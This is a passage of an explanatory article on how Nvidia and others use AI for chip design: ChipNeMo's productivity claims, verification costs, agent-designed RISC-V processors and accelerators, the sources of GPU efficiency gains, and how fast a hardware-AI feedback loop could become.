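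Small percentage savings matter because chip design takes so much labor. If a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, as Dally said in Singapore, a 2 percent saving would be 60 person-years and a 5 percent saving would be 150.

In March 2026, Dally said Nvidia was already seeing gains, though this time he gave no percentage. He said one of the biggest was that junior designers could ask ChipNeMo how a texture unit works instead of asking a senior colleague. Tom's Hardware quotes him calling the model "a very patient mentor".

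The saving is plausible. Liu and colleagues cite internal studies that found debugging and checklist work took as much as 60 percent of a typical designer's time. People who know the answers may be on another continent, so a junior designer can lose hours waiting for a reply that takes minutes to write. Documents also tend to answer basic questions about existing hardware well.

Wrong answers could cancel much of the time saved. Suppose, hypothetically, that each question used to take a senior designer 15 minutes, and a junior designer now spends 5 minutes checking the model's answer. If one answer in 50 contains an error that later takes eight hours to find and fix, errors add an average of almost 10 minutes per question, which eliminates nearly all of the saving. With one such error in 500 answers, the company would save about 9 minutes per question. PC Gamer also raised the worry about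 invented answers, which applies most to junior designers because they are the least able to recognize them. Retrieval helps by giving the engineer a source to check, and Dally said in 2023 that it reduces such errors.

Nvidia does not appear to have published a measurement of the productivity gain, so for now readers have only Dally's word for it. Its test scores measure how good the model's answers were, but not how much time engineers saved after accounting for the time spent checking them. Nvidia could measure this by giving the model to some teams before others, and it would have the records to do so.

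### Whether company training still pays

In 2023 Dally argued that makers of EDA tools could not copy ChipNeMo because they lack Nvidia's 30 years of design documents and code. Liu and colleagues built their own model partly for security, since using an outside company's service would mean sending it confidential designs. Cost was another reason. The 13-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU, while the 70-billion-parameter one must be compressed to fit.

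The revised paper of April 2024 compared the 70-billion-parameter ChipNeMo with a stronger rival, GPT-4, then one of the best general models. ChipNeMo was better at answering questions and writing scripts, and came close on bug reports. GPT-4 was better on VerilogEval, a public benchmark of more than 150 problems in which a model has to write working Verilog. The 13-billion-parameter ChipNeMo had solved 22.4 percent of the VerilogEval problems with human-written descriptions, compared with 9.0 percent for its base model. Nvidia's training therefore helped with Verilog, but using a stronger general model helped more, and the company's advantage was in tasks that involved its private tools and documents.

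These scores are now out of date. General models have become far better at writing code, and they can read much longer documents than the 4,096 tokens available to ChipNeMo in 2023. They still haven't been trained on Nvidia's private designs, but software can find the relevant files and supply them with each request. A general model was already catching up this way in the 2023 chatbot test. Further training probably still helps where the search fails or a private language has little documentation, and a small trained model remains cheaper to run. Nvidia still argues for smaller models on cost in a developer article about code assistance, which describes using a large model to prepare training material for a smaller one.

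Nvidia does not appear to have repeated its 2023 tests with the strongest general models of 2026, so the size of that edge is unknown. It is also unclear how much its engineers still use ChipNeMo. Dally described the model's training in the past tense in March 2026, and by July the company was using AI agents to speed up chip engineering, according to *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026). Liu and colleagues had already proposed in 2023 that models like ChipNeMo could run the design tools themselves.

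## How close AI is to designing a whole GPU

In March 2026 Dally told Jeff Dean that he would love to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and come back to a finished chip. Computer Weekly reported that he admitted this was a long way off. NVCell, PrefixRL and ChipNeMo each handle one job. An automated GPU designer would also have to do the work between those jobs, including deciding what to build and showing that the design works.

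### Why verification takes the longest

In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Dally says he most wants to shorten the stretch from an executable model of the GPU, a program that behaves as the finished chip should, to tape-out. Verification is the longest part of that stretch. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the chip-design startup Verkor, reports that common estimates put verification at over half of a chip project's total spending. Mistakes are expensive because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

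Checking a chip design is difficult because there are so many cases. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to finish. A processor is harder to check because it stores values, so its behavior also depends on what happened earlier. A fault may appear only when two memory requests collide just as a buffer fills up.

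Engineers therefore test a small sample of cases. In simulation and emulation, they run chosen programs on the design and compare the results with the executable model. Only emulation is fast enough for long programs. In formal verification, a tool proves mathematically that a stated property, such as "every request gets an answer", holds for all possible inputs. Such proofs quickly become too large for a computer, so engineers have to break the design into parts and supply intermediate steps.

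Dally said Nvidia wants to "use AI to prove the designs work more quickly". A language model could suggest the intermediate steps, and a wrong suggestion would do little harm because the proof tool would reject it. A mistake in the property being proved is riskier because the tool could correctly prove the wrong thing, as the assertion that ChipNeMo wrote backward shows. AI can also write tests and trace failures to their cause, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia still has to emulate its designs for now.

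*NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Delivers Major AI Keynote in Taiwan* puts the scale at thousands of engineers, millions of tests and billions of hours of computing a year. It also describes a verification agent that Nvidia built with Cadence. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, directs the process and calls specialized agents that write RTL, build test programs, rerun old tests and debug failures.

### A master agent and its specialists

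Dally imagines much the same arrangement for a whole GPU. A master agent would assign work to agents that specialize in particular functions of the chip or in fixing bugs. These agents would negotiate and try again if the result was poor. "They'll have the same kind of meetings we have, but between agents," he said, according to longform.social's *What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026).

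The agents would need to negotiate because the parts of a chip compete for the same area and power. The memory agent might propose a larger cache and the arithmetic agent more multipliers when the chip has room for only one. Someone has to estimate how each choice would affect the programs customers will run. Nvidia already has agents that help with this. Tom's Hardware reports that they run many experiments on possible architectures and narrow down the options, but the article has no figures on how often architects adopt the results.

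Experiments of this kind work best on programs that already exist. In Singapore, Dally described DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that used a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones. A GPU with the older form built into its circuits would have run DeepSeek V3 badly. Architects have to allow for programs that nobody has written yet, which an agent cannot simulate.

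### Processors that agents have designed

The most complete public demonstrations come from outside Nvidia. In Verkor's first demonstration, an agent called Design Conductor received a 219-word specification for a small RISC-V processor and produced a layout in 12 hours. (*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* calls the company "Verkoran".) The agent also had Spike, an existing program that simulates how any RISC-V processor should behave.

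Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the processor one clock tick at a time. It then wrote the RTL and a test for each module, ran whole programs on the design, and checked every value the processor stored against Spike's. In one run, the third stored value was wrong. The agent traced this to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump but still executed, and proposed a fix. Once the programs ran correctly, the agent used timing reports from the layout tools to rewrite the slow parts.

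The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the specified 1.6. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron sold in 2011. They used a 7-nanometer research process and did not manufacture the chip. Without caches, the processor's area is 0.0028 square millimeters, so an 800-square-millimeter GPU could fit about 285,000 copies. That ratio overstates the gap in design work because a GPU repeats the same blocks many times, but the gap is still very large.

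The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software and reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. When the specification did not limit clock ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

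Two months later, in May 2026, the same team reported on a new version that used newer language models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an accelerator that compresses a language model's working memory and calculates attention. The agent chose the architecture itself and finished in 80 hours. The compression method was new and the team knew of no existing hardware for it. That makes it harder to suggest, as some people had about the first processor, that the task was easy because the models had seen similar designs in training.

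The task was still easier than designing a commercial product. The engineers told the agent to leave out all error handling, and they chose the number format and clock speed themselves. The accelerator fits on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacturing, with a 125-megahertz clock. The team had too few servers to simulate a full language model on more than 64 tokens of context, although real requests often use thousands.

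Verification and meeting the clock speed took the most computation, much as they take the most labor in a human team. For a separate 32-bit adder, the agent generated 918,000 test cases, or about one in every 20 trillion possible pairs of inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was now the people reviewing the agent's work.

By October 2026 agents had helped build a more sophisticated processor. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a core that handles up to three instructions at once and can run them out of order, as most modern desktop processors do. It scored 5.61 per megahertz on the CoreMark benchmark, 12 percent above the best published core in the comparison. Verkor's first processor scored about 2.2 per megahertz, but it ran at a far higher clock speed than the new core's 130 megahertz.

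After a change to the core's predictor, which guesses which instructions come next, the processor slowed down permanently at the 238th repetition of the benchmark. A test of 200 repetitions would have missed the problem. The agents traced the cause in the RTL and chose a fix.

These projects show that agents can take a small digital design through every stage done on a computer. The agents had help that the designers of a new GPU lack, because a RISC-V processor has a public specification and a trusted simulator. A new GPU's executable model is itself new and may contain errors.

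### Where the 5,000-fold gain came from

Even an agent that improved only parts of a GPU could speed up the hardware AI runs on. How much it could add depends on where past gains came from. The two largest factors in the 5,000-fold gain Dally described in Singapore were shorter number formats and instructions that each do more arithmetic.

Shorter numbers help so much because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which would give a 64-fold gain by that rule, but Dally puts the total at 32-fold. The difficult part is keeping the model accurate when each number has only 16 possible values. Nvidia's researchers found that they could clip the rare large numbers and use the 16 values for the common small ones. They also give each group of 16 numbers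 its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number.

Instructions that do more arithmetic have less overhead per operation. By Dally's figures, which assume an old 45-nanometer process, fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules of energy, while one multiply-add uses 1.5. An instruction that does one multiply-add therefore uses 31.5 picojoules, nearly all of it overhead. The matrix instruction Nvidia added in 2017 uses 110 picojoules to do 64 multiply-adds, plus the same 30 for overhead, or about 2.2 picojoules per multiply-add. That is a 14-fold reduction, close to the factor of about 13 that Dally's breakdown leaves for such instructions.

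The newer GPUs also use more power. A slide on the National Academies website shows the same 5,000-fold gain alongside a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that power per GPU rose about fourfold.

Dally's list sorts gains by technique, not by who or what designed each circuit, so it doesn't show whether AI tools contributed. An AI tool could have contributed by designing smaller adders, for example, which would leave room for more arithmetic units. But the matrix instruction came four years before Nvidia published NVCell, and support for skipping zeros also came before NVCell, so AI could have contributed only to the later part of the increase.

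The area that AI saved also looks small. If AI-designed circuits cover 0.7 square millimeters of a Hopper GPU, as estimated earlier, a 25 percent saving would have freed about 0.2 square millimeters, or 0.03 percent of the chip. The circuits may matter more if they are on the paths that limit the clock speed, but Nvidia has not published evidence of this.

### 3,000 person-years and 80 person-months

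NVCell's 80 person-months are 6.7 person-years, or about 0.2 percent of the estimated 3,000 person-years for a new GPU. That estimate comes from the question session, according to the summary that accompanies the transcript *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. The summary doesn't specify which kinds of work the estimate includes, so it is best treated as a rough figure.

That percentage understates NVCell's value in some ways. Engineers need the cells before they can finish a layout, so getting a library months earlier may let Nvidia finish the whole chip sooner. Nvidia can use the same library in several chips. It can also redraw the library quickly if the factory changes its design rules, or compare two versions before choosing one. A person-year count also leaves out any improvement in the cells themselves.

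The comparison shows how much work remains. Verification may have taken half of the 3,000 person-years, though this is only a guess based on its share of spending. If so, an agent that saved a tenth of the verification labor would save 150 person-years, more than 20 times what NVCell saves on one library.

### How fast the loop could become

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a feedback loop in which GPUs train the AI that helps design the next GPUs, which then run the design tools better. In July 2026 Nvidia announced two further links in this loop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), agents built with Nvidia's toolkit can now call its physics and mathematics software directly. Tim Costa, who heads computational engineering at Nvidia, told Burt that AI doesn't replace physics or design rules, but lets engineers check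 designs against them more often.

The second link is Vera, Nvidia's own central processor, which the company uses to run the design software for its next chips, including Rosa, a processor due in 2028. Nvidia reports up to 1.5 times higher performance on selected verification and simulation jobs and calls the arrangement a "continuous feedback loop". Burt says the comparison was with AMD's Epyc processors. This part of the loop has little to do with AI designing chips, since Vera would speed up the same software for any chip company. If simulation took half of a project's time, running it 1.5 times faster would shorten the project by a sixth.

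The loop could plausibly become much faster. Most of Dally's 5,000-fold gain came from changes to the design, and agents could try many more such changes in parallel. Krishna and colleagues predict in their first paper that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months, instead of the current 18 to 36. They are forecasting the success of their own product, but the progress between their two papers gives the forecast some support.

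Software could improve even sooner because it doesn't have to be manufactured. Dally said that six months of tuning made Nvidia's H100 GPU 2.5 to 3 times faster on an independent benchmark, with no change to the hardware. He also credited better models with much of the gain in efficiency over the years. An AI system that wrote better GPU code or found a more efficient model could benefit from the improvement within days.

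Faster design shortens only part of the time it takes to get a new chip into use. Suppose design takes 24 months, and manufacturing, testing and installation take another 12. If agents cut design to 4 months, the total falls from 36 months to 16, so design becomes six times faster but the whole cycle only 2.25 times faster. Even instant design would leave 12 months. Companies shorten the gap between products by working on several generations at once, but an improvement discovered today still has to go through all the remaining steps before AI can run on it.

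The design stage also has delays. Dean told Dally that software built for people, such as compilers, will hold back agents that work much faster, and that engineers will have to redesign it. Chip-design tools can run for many hours on one layout, so an agent that thinks ten times faster gains little while it waits for them. Verkor's engineers found that the agent's output then waits for people.

Past gains may also be hard to repeat. "Some of the easy things have been mined," Dally said in Singapore, although he still expected several more doublings. Instruction overhead, for example, is down to about 11 percent of the energy spent on arithmetic, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about 11 percent. Number formats have more room for improvement, and he said Nvidia can go well below 4 bits, but each step will be harder than the last.

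Moving data leaves more room for improvement. Fetching the data for a 4-bit multiply-add from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy as the calculation, according to Dally's remarks in Computer Weekly. Nvidia hopes to reduce that energy by stacking memory on top of the GPU, which could provide ten times the bandwidth for the same power. Agents can help design the stack, but learning to manufacture and cool it requires physical experiments. For the next few years, AI will probably speed itself up more by improving software than by designing new chips.

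### Self-improving AI and hardware jobs

In the same conversation, Dally raised the question of self-improvement, asking Dean how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, select data and train its own successor. Dean answered that AI was "not quite there yet", but that researchers could already describe a research direction in ordinary language and have a system explore it. He called this a partnership between capable researchers and capable agents. The press accounts don't report Dally giving his own answer. He presented automated chip design as a way to save engineers' time, and the accounts don't report him connecting it with risks from AI.

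According to the summary of the Singapore lecture, Dally predicted that agents will take over entry-level coding jobs while opportunities in hardware grow. NUS School of Computing quotes him as saying, "I believe there will continue to be strong opportunities in hardware."

That prediction is hard to reconcile with his wish for a GPU designed during a ski trip, unless the wish is very far from coming true. Writing RTL is a form of coding, and agents already do it. Both views could hold for a while if cheaper design leads companies to build many more kinds of chip, as Krishna and colleagues expect. In the future they describe, senior engineers would benefit because they would choose the goals and judge the results while agents ran the tools. Junior engineers have traditionally learned that judgment by doing the work the agents would take over.
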